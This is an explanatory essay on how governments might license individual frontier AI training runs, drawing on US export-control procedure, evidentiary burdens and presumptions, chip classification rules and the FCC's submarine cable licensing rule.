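# Presumption of denial or presumption of approval in the individual licensing of AI training runs

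## What an individual license for a training run would be

An individual license for a training run is a government's permission for one named computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Officials grant or refuse it after reviewing an application. Such a license makes sense only if a rule forbids unlicensed runs. No country appears to have such a rule as of December 2026, though researchers have discussed one since 2023 and two members of the US Congress included a similar rule in a bill in September 2026. Any such rule is hard to apply when an application proves neither that the run is safe nor that it is dangerous. Export control law, under which governments license the sale abroad of chips, missile parts and other sensitive goods, has several ways of deciding such cases and a detailed procedure for handling individual applications.

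### Training runs, and the case for a gate before them

An AI model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program running on chips in a data center feeds the model text and other data and changes the numbers little by little until the model predicts the next piece of text well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that this fairly simple procedure gives models surprisingly broad abilities. The whole computation is the training run, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

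A frontier training run is one that produces a model at or beyond the capability of the best existing models. Regulators cannot measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet, so they have used computation as a stand-in. Belfield reports that by 2024 a common threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the figure for GPT-4, and that governments intended to raise it over time. Computation is only a rough stand-in because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, better data and new algorithms can also yield a leading model. A license requirement tied to computation alone would therefore miss some frontier runs and catch some harmless ones.

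Belfield argues for a government check earlier than release because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. A check at release would give inspectors a finished model to test, but by then a thief could have copied the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced. It would also miss any model that a company keeps for its own use. Large training runs are easy to find, too, because they need expensive infrastructure and chips from a handful of suppliers.

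An official who decides on a license before training has to judge a model that nobody has built, using its planned size, the developer's forecasts and the developer's precautions. Belfield concedes that rules tied to actual capabilities would be more direct, but relies on computation because the capabilities become known too late.

### From a moratorium to a license

A moratorium forbids frontier training runs for a time. A moratorium without exceptions needs inspectors but no licensing office, because every request would be refused. If lawmakers allow exemptions that permit training despite the ban, somebody has to decide who qualifies.

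Exempting categories of runs, such as medical research, and letting developers judge whether they fit works badly for frontier models because they are general-purpose. A model good at medicine may well also be good at designing toxins or breaking into computers, so an official can learn little about it from the developer's stated aim. Reviewing each application avoids this problem, and the caseload need not be large. Belfield expected regulation to concern 5 to 10 companies, with frontier runs only once or twice a year. Even if ten companies each trained two such models a year, the office would receive only twenty applications.

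An individual license covers one training run, whereas a class authorization covers every run that meets published conditions, such as a cap on computation. A developer whose run meets those conditions can start without filing an application.

### The life of one application

US export licensing shows what individual review involves. The federal export regulations (15 CFR Part 750) set out the steps that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security follows. Suppose Congress copied these steps for training runs and a company wanted to train one model.

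The clock starts when the office registers the company's application by entering it into its electronic system. If gaps prevent registration and officials cannot reach the company to fix them, they send the application back with a list of what is missing. They can also return a registered application without action if a crucial gap remains, and a resubmission then counts as a new application with a new clock. This completeness check would be a serious matter for a training run, because someone would have to decide how fully the company must forecast the abilities of a model it has not yet built.

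Within nine days of registration, the office must request more information, return the application because the activity needs no license, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. In export cases those are chiefly Defense, State and Energy, which concentrates on goods that matter for nuclear proliferation. A department has 30 days from referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite their legal basis. A department that sends no reasoned recommendation in that time counts as having no objection.

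When the departments disagree, the case goes to the first in a series of committees, and a department that loses at one level can appeal to the next.

| Stage | Longest time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by the licensing office | 9 days | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 days | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 days | 53 |
| Time for a department to appeal | 5 days | 58 |
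| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 days | 69 |
| Time for a department to appeal | 5 days | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 days | 85 |
| Time for a department to appeal to the President | 5 days | 90 |

The stages add up to the overall limit of 90 days, within which the office must resolve an application or refer it to the President. A case can last much longer, because the count pauses while the applicant answers questions, while officials check that the recipient is genuine and reliable, and while other governments give assurances or take part in consultations. A regulator of training runs would probably need similar pauses to inspect a data center or test an earlier model from the same developer.

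If the office decides against the application, it has five days to send a notice of intent to deny. The notice gives the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the considerations behind the decision. It also names an official the applicant can discuss the case with and describes any modifications or restrictions that would allow the office to reconsider. For a training run, these might include a smaller computation, stronger protection of the weights, or a pause partway through for testing. The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless the office announces by the 45th day after the notice that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final without further notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

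So under the same procedure, an application moves forward if a consulted department doesn't reply, but fails if the office says nothing more after a notice of intent to deny. Defaults like these can decide a case before anyone has settled its merits, and legislators writing a law on training runs would have to choose each one deliberately.

A license covers only the items, end uses and parties described in the application, subject to any conditions. A false statement in the application voids the license from the date of issue, and officials can revoke it without notice. A few minor changes, such as a lower price, are allowed under the existing license, but most others require a replacement. This rule fits training poorly because engineers may alter the data and settings during a run that lasts months, whereas a shipment of machine tools stays the same from application to delivery. A training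 license would need its own list of permitted changes, or the developer would have to seek a replacement every few weeks.

If an application is still doubtful after these steps, officials decide it under a review policy, the published instruction on which way to lean for that class of applications. US export rules set out these policies separately from the steps, and they vary by goods, destination and user.

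### Where things stand in December 2026

AI law in the United States relies mostly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Where governments do ask for permission or testing in advance, they have focused on a model's release rather than its training. Federal officials cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for broad launch in July 2026, which the Center for American Progress regards as formalizing government approval of releases. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of models above a computation threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would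 push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the testing would come before a model reaches the market. Other bills would let a model go ahead unless the government blocks it.

Proposals to require permission before training go back at least to a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whose 24 listed contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper treated licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisory authority with power to punish violations. It considered licenses for deploying frontier models and "potentially" for developing them. It also listed risk assessment before training among the standards that future models might warrant. Its summary of the scheme contains no review policy, which is unsurprising because the paper had not settled whether training would need a license at all.

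Belfield's proposal, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, goes further, in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, possibly in the form of a safety case (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe), with details of expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. Eventually regulators would approve particular runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Companies would have a strong reason to take part, since governments could withhold the large stocks of advanced chips that a frontier run needs. Belfield does not mention a presumption either way for these approvals, but says that a run should not happen if regulators cannot be assured that the risks are low enough, which means that an applicant would be refused when the evidence is inconclusive.

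The closest thing to legislation is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

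According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department's rules would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The explicit approval therefore comes at release, and the rules would determine whether officials could also stop a run from starting by rejecting its plan. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the sponsors' summary includes no exemption that would let a particular advanced run go ahead during the pause. The summary also does not assign the burden of proof once the pause ends.

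The bill's list of "precursor" traits may matter more to a future applicant than any of this. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the list, any one item of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Since the sponsors have said that current models can automate such research, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. If that reading is right, the department could hardly license a frontier run under any review policy, because the statute would forbid developing the model. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder practice, in which the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which presupposes a model that has them. The question may not matter in practice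 for some time, since Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

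The drafters of a treaty that halted training but allowed exemptions would also have to decide whether an international body or each national government should rule on requests. Under Belfield's international scheme, national regulators would oversee runs and an international agency would certify their regimes. Countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Unless the treaty also set a common review policy, one certified regulator could still lean toward approving an application that another would lean toward denying.

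### Wrongful approval and wrongful denial

A licensing office can make two kinds of error: approving a run that should be stopped (a wrongful approval) or denying one that should be allowed (a wrongful denial). "Wrongful" describes the outcome and implies no fault in the official, who may carefully review a misleading file and still approve a dangerous run. The sponsors of the American bill have described the stakes on both sides. Sanders warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and Casar spoke of the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring.

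Suppose that twenty applications arrive in a year. Officials can see that eight are safe and two are dangerous, but they cannot tell whether the other ten are safe, and two of those are dangerous. Approving all ten doubtful applications would produce two wrongful approvals and no wrongful denials, while refusing them all would produce eight wrongful denials and no wrongful approvals. Changing the review policy trades one kind of error for the other, and only better evidence reduces the number of doubtful applications. These counts alone do not show which policy is better, since two disasters could do far more harm than the loss of eight models, or the two dangerous runs might have done only modest harm.

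A wrongful denial is also harder to discover than a wrongful approval. If officials wrongly approve a run, people can test the resulting model, and it may cause visible harm. A denial leaves no model to examine, so officials may never learn that they refused a safe run unless another developer trains a similar model elsewhere.

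## What a presumption does to a decision

Officials have to decide on an application even when the evidence does not settle whether the training run is safe. A presumption determines whether they approve or deny the application in that case. The term comes from the law of evidence, where lawyers distinguish between who has to bring evidence, who has to convince the decision-maker, and how convinced the decision-maker must be.

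### Two burdens and a standard

The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point or lose on it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Under the "more likely than not" standard, which lawyers also call a preponderance of the evidence, any probability above 50% is enough. The "clear and convincing" standard is higher, and writers often put it near 75%, although the phrase contains no number.

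Lawmakers can set the burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof separately. They could require a developer to produce test results for its previous model, then require the regulator to persuade an appeal board that the new run is dangerous. They could also put both burdens on the developer but set only a modest standard of proof. The one constraint is that a standard of proof can apply only to a burden of persuasion, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994).

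That case shows how much can depend on the burden of persuasion. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. Michael Santoro's widow claimed benefits because her husband injured his back and neck at work and died of nerve cancer soon afterward. On both claims, an administrative judge found the evidence evenly balanced on points that mattered, and awarded benefits under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which resolved ties in the claimant's favor.

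The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. Section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies operate, puts the "burden of proof" on the proponent of a rule or order. The majority read those words as the burden of persuasion, so a claimant must lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. The widow in the Santoro case had first won benefits on evenly balanced evidence. American Equity Underwriters, an insurance business that follows such claims, reports that a judge later found the evidence evenly balanced at best, so her claim failed under the new reading.

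### The default for license applicants, and the export exemption

Section 556(d) governs the formal, trial-like hearings that some statutes require, which can include licensing hearings. The congressional committees that reported on the Act in 1945 and 1946 expected an applicant to make a prima facie showing, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody answers it. They wrote that no agency may then "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence." The majority in *Greenwich Collieries* saw no conflict between this duty to answer and a burden of persuasion on the applicant. Justice Souter, dissenting, thought the same reports showed that Congress had meant only a burden of production. He also quoted New York lawyers who had complained in 1945 that the sentence placing the burden of proof on an order's proponent was confusing for licenses, because the applicant is the proponent of an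 order granting one and the agency is the proponent of an order denying it.

If Congress required formal hearings on training runs and added nothing about proof, the developer would have to show that its case was more likely right than not. The Supreme Court chose that standard over "clear and convincing" evidence in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), and held in 1994 that an agency cannot allocate the burden of persuasion in a way that conflicts with the Administrative Procedure Act. A regulator probably could not decide evenly balanced cases in developers' favor merely by publishing a presumption of approval, or demand clear and convincing evidence merely by publishing a presumption of denial. Congress could do either, because the Act's section on burden of proof allows other statutes to set different rules.

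Almost none of this applies to export licensing. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts export control functions from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5, with two listed exceptions. An applicant therefore cannot rely on section 556 for a default burden, a standard of proof or a duty on the agency to answer credible evidence. Nor can a company use the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions, sections 701 to 706, to ask a court to overturn a denial as arbitrary. For most purposes, it can only appeal within the agency.

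The exemption also lets officials change the rules quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites it as authority to act without prior notice and public comment. An export applicant may therefore face a new review policy without warning, and will rarely find a court ruling on what the policy means. A law on training runs would have the same effect if it copied export procedure, including the exemption.

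### Thayer, Morgan and "presumption of denial"

In court, a presumption usually means that the judge infers one fact from another. Ondecko benefited from one. If a miner had black lung disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the judge presumed that the work had caused the disease. If the mine operator offered no contrary evidence, the miner won that point. Legal scholars have long disagreed about what should happen when the operator does offer some, such as a doctor's opinion that the disease had another cause.

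In the 1890s, James Bradley Thayer argued that a presumption only obliges the other side to produce evidence. Once they do, the presumption vanishes, which is why lawyers speak of a "bursting bubble," and the miner has to persuade the judge in the ordinary way. Edmund Morgan, a later scholar, thought a presumption should also shift the burden of persuasion. The operator would then have to convince the judge that something else caused the disease, and the miner would win if the evidence were evenly balanced.

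Federal courts mostly follow Thayer. In civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party a presumption operates against to produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally. The rule applies unless a federal statute provides otherwise, and Harvard Wiki's *Conflicting Presumptions* calls its exact effect somewhat unclear. Florida's legislators avoided part of the difficulty by creating two kinds of presumption. According to *The Evidence Code*, a guide for trial lawyers, one affects the burden of producing evidence, while the other affects the burden of proof and can shift the burden of persuasion.

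Export rules seldom make the choice so plain. A December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips, is typical. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports a presumption of approval for companies if neither they nor their ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of denial for all others. Neither phrase identifies a burden or a standard. Rule 301 doesn't supply them because it applies to civil cases in court, and the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't because of the exemption.

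An official who took Thayer's view of a presumption of denial would ask the applicant for some relevant evidence and then weigh the case without favoring either outcome, which is hardly different from case-by-case review. On Morgan's view, the applicant would have to persuade the official and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The official might also read the phrase as an instruction to refuse nearly every application, which would make it a policy of denial in effect. We can tell which reading officials have adopted only from how they decide applications.

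The two presumptions do not have equal and opposite effects. In a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the applicant already bears the burden of persuasion and so loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A presumption of denial therefore matters only if it also raises the standard of proof. A presumption of approval that shifted the burden of persuasion would make the applicant win those evenly balanced cases.

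### Rules that resemble a presumption

A ban can take the form of a presumption. If a statute requires officials to conclusively presume that every run above some size is unsafe, no evidence can help the developer. *Key Points*, a summary of the law on Rule 301, explains that such conclusive presumptions are really substantive rules of law. The same is true of a presumption of denial that officials never allow anyone to overcome. A developer can test for this by asking the regulator to describe an application that would succeed.

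A presumption also differs from a prior probability, which is what a reviewer believes about an application before seeing its evidence. A regulator might think 95% of frontier runs are safe and still presume denial, out of fear of the remaining 5%. The two can be confused when the developer offers no evidence. If reviewers may count their general belief as proof, they can treat the run as 95% likely to be safe, and the application passes a "more likely than not" test even under a presumption of denial. A burden of production prevents this by requiring the developer to present evidence about the particular run before anyone weighs probabilities.

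Completeness requirements apply earlier in the process. An official who returns an application because it omits the data center's location has not judged the run, and the developer can add the location and refile. Checking completeness is harder to separate from judging the run when the missing item is evidence of safety. If the office will not register an application without a full safety case, its filing rules impose a burden of production, and it can block developers without ever denying an application.

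A default on silence determines the result when an official misses a deadline. Unlike a presumption, it applies even when nobody has weighed the evidence. Export procedure has some defaults that favor the applicant and others that favor refusal, and a legislature can combine either kind with either presumption. If it combined a presumption of denial with automatic approval after 90 days, officials would refuse the doubtful applications they finished reviewing, but the ones they didn't finish, probably the most complicated, would be approved. With a presumption of approval and automatic denial, an understaffed office could block safe runs by leaving their applications in the queue.

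### Presuming that a chip is controlled

A presumption of denial concerns an outcome, whereas Ondecko's presumption concerned a fact, the cause of a disease. US export law also has a prominent presumption of fact about chips.

Many chip designers pay a foundry to make their chips, and sometimes pay a third company to package them, which means enclosing and connecting the finished silicon. US rules control exports of chips powerful enough for advanced AI, under the classification 3A090.a. A foundry has to know whether a customer's chip is in that class, but it has relied largely on the customer's word. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was unsafe. Designers may misstate a chip's performance, contracts may forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and the file may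 not show the performance anyway. A customer could also keep each chip just below the number of transistors that would raise suspicion, then hire a packager to build it into a more powerful product.

The Bureau responded by starting from facts that a foundry can check. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a foundry must presume that a logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers if it comes from a "16/14 nanometer" manufacturing process or a finer one, or has non-planar transistors. A foundry always knows its own process but may never learn the chip's true performance.

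The 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer has government approval or counts as authorized. The first approved list had 33 names, among them Apple and Nvidia. Authorized designers had to have headquarters in Taiwan or certain other trusted countries, no ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and an agreement to supply information about themselves through the foundry.
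- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests to its features. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists a count below 30 billion transistors, or the absence of high-bandwidth memory, among the facts it has to confirm.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies attests to the transistor count of the finished product.

In November 2026 the Bureau narrowed these options. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that attestations by foundries and packagers no longer help a designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country of concern such as China or Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer has to be approved or authorized itself. According to 이, the aim was to stop Chinese-backed front companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI chips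 into parts small enough to stay under the transistor limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the change as a reduction in the "pathways to overcome" the presumption, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 19 as the effective date.

Before the change, a Singaporean firm with a chip of 5 billion transistors could overcome the presumption by having its foundry package the chip and attest to the count. Now even an accurate count does not help unless the firm also gains approved or authorized status. Each time regulators remove a showing that can rebut a presumption of fact, they bring the presumption closer to a conclusive one. The chip rule also fits neither Thayer's theory nor Morgan's, because a listed showing overcomes the presumption without any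 weighing of evidence, and unlisted evidence has no effect.

The presumption of fact about chips helps determine whether an export needs a license, and a review policy then determines how officials treat the application. Regulators can change one without the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, and left the presumption of fact to a separate rule ten months later.

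A licensing law for training runs would probably need both kinds of presumption. Computation is only a rough sign of a frontier model, so officials might presume that any run above a set size is a frontier training run unless the developer shows otherwise on a ground listed in the law, for example that the model will learn only from weather records. That developer would not need a license. Everyone else above the threshold would have to apply for one, and the review policy would decide the doubtful cases.

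### One application under three review policies

Suppose a developer trained its last model with 10²⁶ FLOP and applies to train the next with ten times as much. Its application is complete, describing the data center, the planned computation and the precautions. The dispute is over whether the run would be acceptably safe with those precautions.

Suppose also that the drafters followed Morgan. Under a presumption of denial, the developer has to persuade the reviewer that the run is acceptably safe, while under a presumption of approval, the regulator has to persuade the reviewer that it is not. Case-by-case review states no presumption, and here the law assigns no burden of persuasion either. The reviewer might find (a) no evidence on safety from either side, (b) evenly balanced evidence, or (c) evidence that leaves the reviewer 60% confident that the run is safe.

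| Review policy | (a) No evidence | (b) Evenly balanced | (c) 60% convinced, "more likely than not" | (c) 60% convinced, "clear and convincing" (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial | Deny | Deny | Approve | Deny |
| Case-by-case review | No set answer | No set answer | Approval likely | No set answer |
| Presumption of approval | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |

In (a) and (b), the two presumptions give opposite results, and case-by-case review does not settle the result. The reviewer must still decide, so they need another tie-breaker. In a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act, that would be the developer's burden of persuasion, so case-by-case review would produce the same denials as a presumption of denial.

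In (c), both presumptions lead to approval under the "more likely than not" standard, because the developer's 60% exceeds 50% and the regulator's 40% does not. Raising the standard to "clear and convincing" (75%) changes the result to denial under a presumption of denial, because the developer's 60% is now too low. The result under a presumption of approval stays the same, since the regulator's 40% was already too low. Under case-by-case review, the higher standard cannot be applied until the law gives someone the burden of persuasion. If the developer had that burden, the reviewer would deny the license.

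Once both sides have offered evidence, the choice of presumption matters little under the ordinary civil standard of proof and a great deal under a stricter one. Let *p* be the reviewer's confidence that the run is safe and *s* the standard of proof. Under a presumption of denial, the reviewer approves the run only when *p* is greater than *s*. Under a presumption of approval, the reviewer denies it only when 1 − *p* is greater than *s*, which means *p* is less than 1 − *s*. The two presumptions therefore lead to different decisions whenever *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. At the civil standard of 50%, that happens only when *p* is exactly 50%. At 75%, it happens for every application with *p* between 25% and 75%, a range that could include many frontier runs.

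Thayer's theory would change the outcome in case (b). Under his theory, a presumption of approval vanishes once the regulator produces a credible warning about the run. If the developer bears the burden of persuasion by default, the evenly balanced application then fails. The same published wording would therefore lead to approval under Morgan's theory and denial under Thayer's.

Drafters can also give the two sides different standards of proof. If the regulator could overcome a presumption of approval by showing a 30% chance that the run is unsafe, the reviewer would deny the application in (c), where the chance is 40%. The reviewer would approve the same application under a presumption of denial that the developer could overcome by showing that the run is more likely than not safe. A presumption of approval can therefore be stricter than a presumption of denial, depending on the standards.

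The percentages also mean little until the regulator defines "acceptably safe." If it means that the run will cause no catastrophe, a reviewer who is 60% convinced sees a 40% chance of one, and few people would want that run to start. If it means that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, the remaining 40% may mostly reflect doubt about whether the chance is closer to two in a million. The right standard depends on the harm each kind of error would do, but the regulator first has to write down exactly what the reviewer must be convinced of.

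## Presumption of denial

US export officials apply three published formulas against license applications: a policy of denial, a "strong presumption of denial" and a presumption of denial. The rules containing these formulas are often only a sentence or two long and omit both the standard of proof and the facts that would justify approval. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses undersea cables, specified both when it adopted a presumption against certain applicants in 2025. Its rule is a better starting point for a law on training runs than most export control rules, although one of its tests would be impossible for a frontier developer to pass.

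### Three degrees of refusal

The rules on Russia and Belarus have the strictest wording. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Application Review Policy* (2022), officials apply a policy of denial to most goods on the US control list, to anything meant for the two countries' militaries, and to luxury goods. They instead review applications case by case for flight safety, maritime safety, civil nuclear safety, humanitarian needs, government space cooperation, and sales to certain subsidiaries and joint ventures of US and allied companies. "Humanitarian needs" covers basic food, medicine and medical devices, and telecommunications that give people access to information.

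An exception does not guarantee a license, but it gives officials a definite question to answer. For aircraft parts needed for safe flight, they consider whether the sale would benefit the Russian or Belarusian government or defense sector, so the exporter knows what its evidence should address. Exporters outside the exceptions lack that guidance. Exceptions can also give officials many more applications to review. ArentFox Schiff expected a wave of applications from Western companies with Russian subsidiaries, and reported the Bureau's estimate that its February 2022 rule would add 2,445 applications a year.

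The phrase "strong presumption of denial" comes from an international agreement on missiles. "Strong" suggests a policy stricter than an ordinary presumption but less strict than a policy of denial. However, the word does not correspond to any standard of proof, and officials use the labels loosely. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) explains how the agency was relaxing the "strong presumption of denial" for some drones, but the binding note it added to the regulations exempts those drones from a "policy of denial."

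An ordinary presumption of denial needs very little text. Section 744.17 of the export regulations (eCFR, *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*) restricts sales of processors for military use in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. It covers chips that perform as few as 5 billion floating-point operations per second, which an ordinary phone now exceeds. The license review standard, in paragraph (c), is a single sentence stating a presumption of denial. Section 744.22 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*) covers every item under US export jurisdiction if the exporter knows it is for military intelligence in listed countries. Its paragraph (e) also states the presumption in one sentence.

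Other presumptions attach to particular companies. The Entity List names foreign organizations that need special scrutiny, and exporters usually need a license to supply them. Each organization's entry states its review policy, so two listed companies can face different policies (Holland & Knight, 2024). The presumption can also depend on a shipment's route. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 chip from the United States to China case by case, but shipments of the same chip from a third country still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026).

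The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied a presumption of denial directly to AI models. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that officials were to presume denial. The rule also set a policy of denial for chips once a country had received its quota, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so it provides sample wording but no evidence of how the presumption would work in practice.

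The rule that rescinded it introduced a control with a milder review policy. Since November 19, 2026, section 744.24 has required exporters to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that the center will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on chips they access remotely, but officials will review the applications case by case, with no presumption of denial.

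The threshold in section 744.24 is also low by the standards of frontier training. Morrison Foerster put it at 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A milder policy makes some sense for a threshold this far below the frontier, because many applications will concern ordinary cloud computing. The Bureau exempted one large commercial use, the recommender systems of online shops and social media.

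### What an applicant has left to prove

A company needs a license under section 744.17 only if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips are for military use, or if the Bureau has told it so. If the company could show that the use was civilian, it would not need to apply. Almost every applicant therefore concedes military use, which is what worries officials most, and has to win approval on some other ground that the section does not specify.

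Section 744.22 requires applicants to disclose everything they know about the military-intelligence use, which amounts to a burden of production on the facts against them, but it does not specify which facts would count in their favor. An exporter might argue that the item is trivial, that the buyer could get it elsewhere, or that the sale would serve an American interest, and officials could accept or reject any of these arguments.

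Vague wording helps a government that wants to refuse nearly everything but stay free to approve a rare sale for diplomatic reasons. A list of winning arguments would limit that freedom and let exporters tailor their applications to it. But vague wording works badly if the government wants useful evidence from applicants, because they can't tell what to collect. A regulator of training runs would need that evidence more than an export official does, because intelligence agencies can investigate a foreign buyer, while the developer holds most of the information about a planned run.

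### The submarine cable rule

A company needs an FCC license to land an undersea communications cable in the United States. Under the FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), the agency presumes that an applicant is unqualified if it:

- is under the ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary, a term that at the time covered China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela's Maduro government;
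- appears on the FCC's Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk; or
- has lost or failed to get an FCC authorization on national security and law enforcement grounds, or is an affiliate or subsidiary of a company that has.

Ownership stakes as small as 10% can count. The same presumption applies to anyone who wants to land a cable in a foreign adversary country, whatever their ownership.

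The rule settles most of the questions that the export rules leave open. Applicants can overcome these presumptions by showing that they fall outside the presumption's scope, that the license would pose no risk to national security, or that its national security benefits would substantially outweigh any risks. They need clear and convincing evidence in each case, and the FCC will deny the application if they fail.

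The FCC could choose this high standard because the hearing it holds is informal. The Supreme Court's "more likely than not" standard in *Steadman* applies to formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act. The statute on cable licenses requires only "due notice and hearing," which the FCC reads as allowing an informal process based on written submissions. A law on training runs with similar wording might give its regulator the same freedom, but writing the standard into the statute would be a safer choice for Congress.

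NASCA, a submarine cable industry group, wanted a test that considered license conditions and other safeguards. The FCC refused, citing the threat that foreign adversaries pose to critical infrastructure. Its choice is easier to defend for cables than it would be for AI. If the FCC distrusts a cable's owner, it has little reason to trust that owner's promises. But a developer's precautions are much of what a regulator has to judge about a training run, and a test that ignored them would treat careful and careless developers alike.

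The presumption also saves officials work. The FCC normally refers applications with significant foreign ownership to a committee led by the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, but it plans to skip this step for applicants who face the presumption. It can therefore deny a license without a full security investigation, but it also learns less about applicants who might have deserved approval.

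The ordinary procedure is much slower, as the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) illustrates. Digitalsystem, a California company 70% owned by a Chinese citizen, applied in March 2024 to carry telecommunications traffic between the United States and other countries. The security committee recommended denial two years later, and the FCC denied the application in June 2026. The cable presumption did not apply to this kind of license, so the FCC used its general public-interest test. It made findings on Chinese control of the company, on the company's partnerships and planned operations, and on whether the company would honor an agreement to reduce the risks.

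Even without a presumption, Digitalsystem had the burden of showing that its license would serve the public interest. Had it applied for a cable license, its ownership alone would probably have triggered the presumption, though the result might well have been the same. The cable rule adds a higher standard of proof to the applicant's ordinary burden and lets the FCC refuse without making most of those findings.

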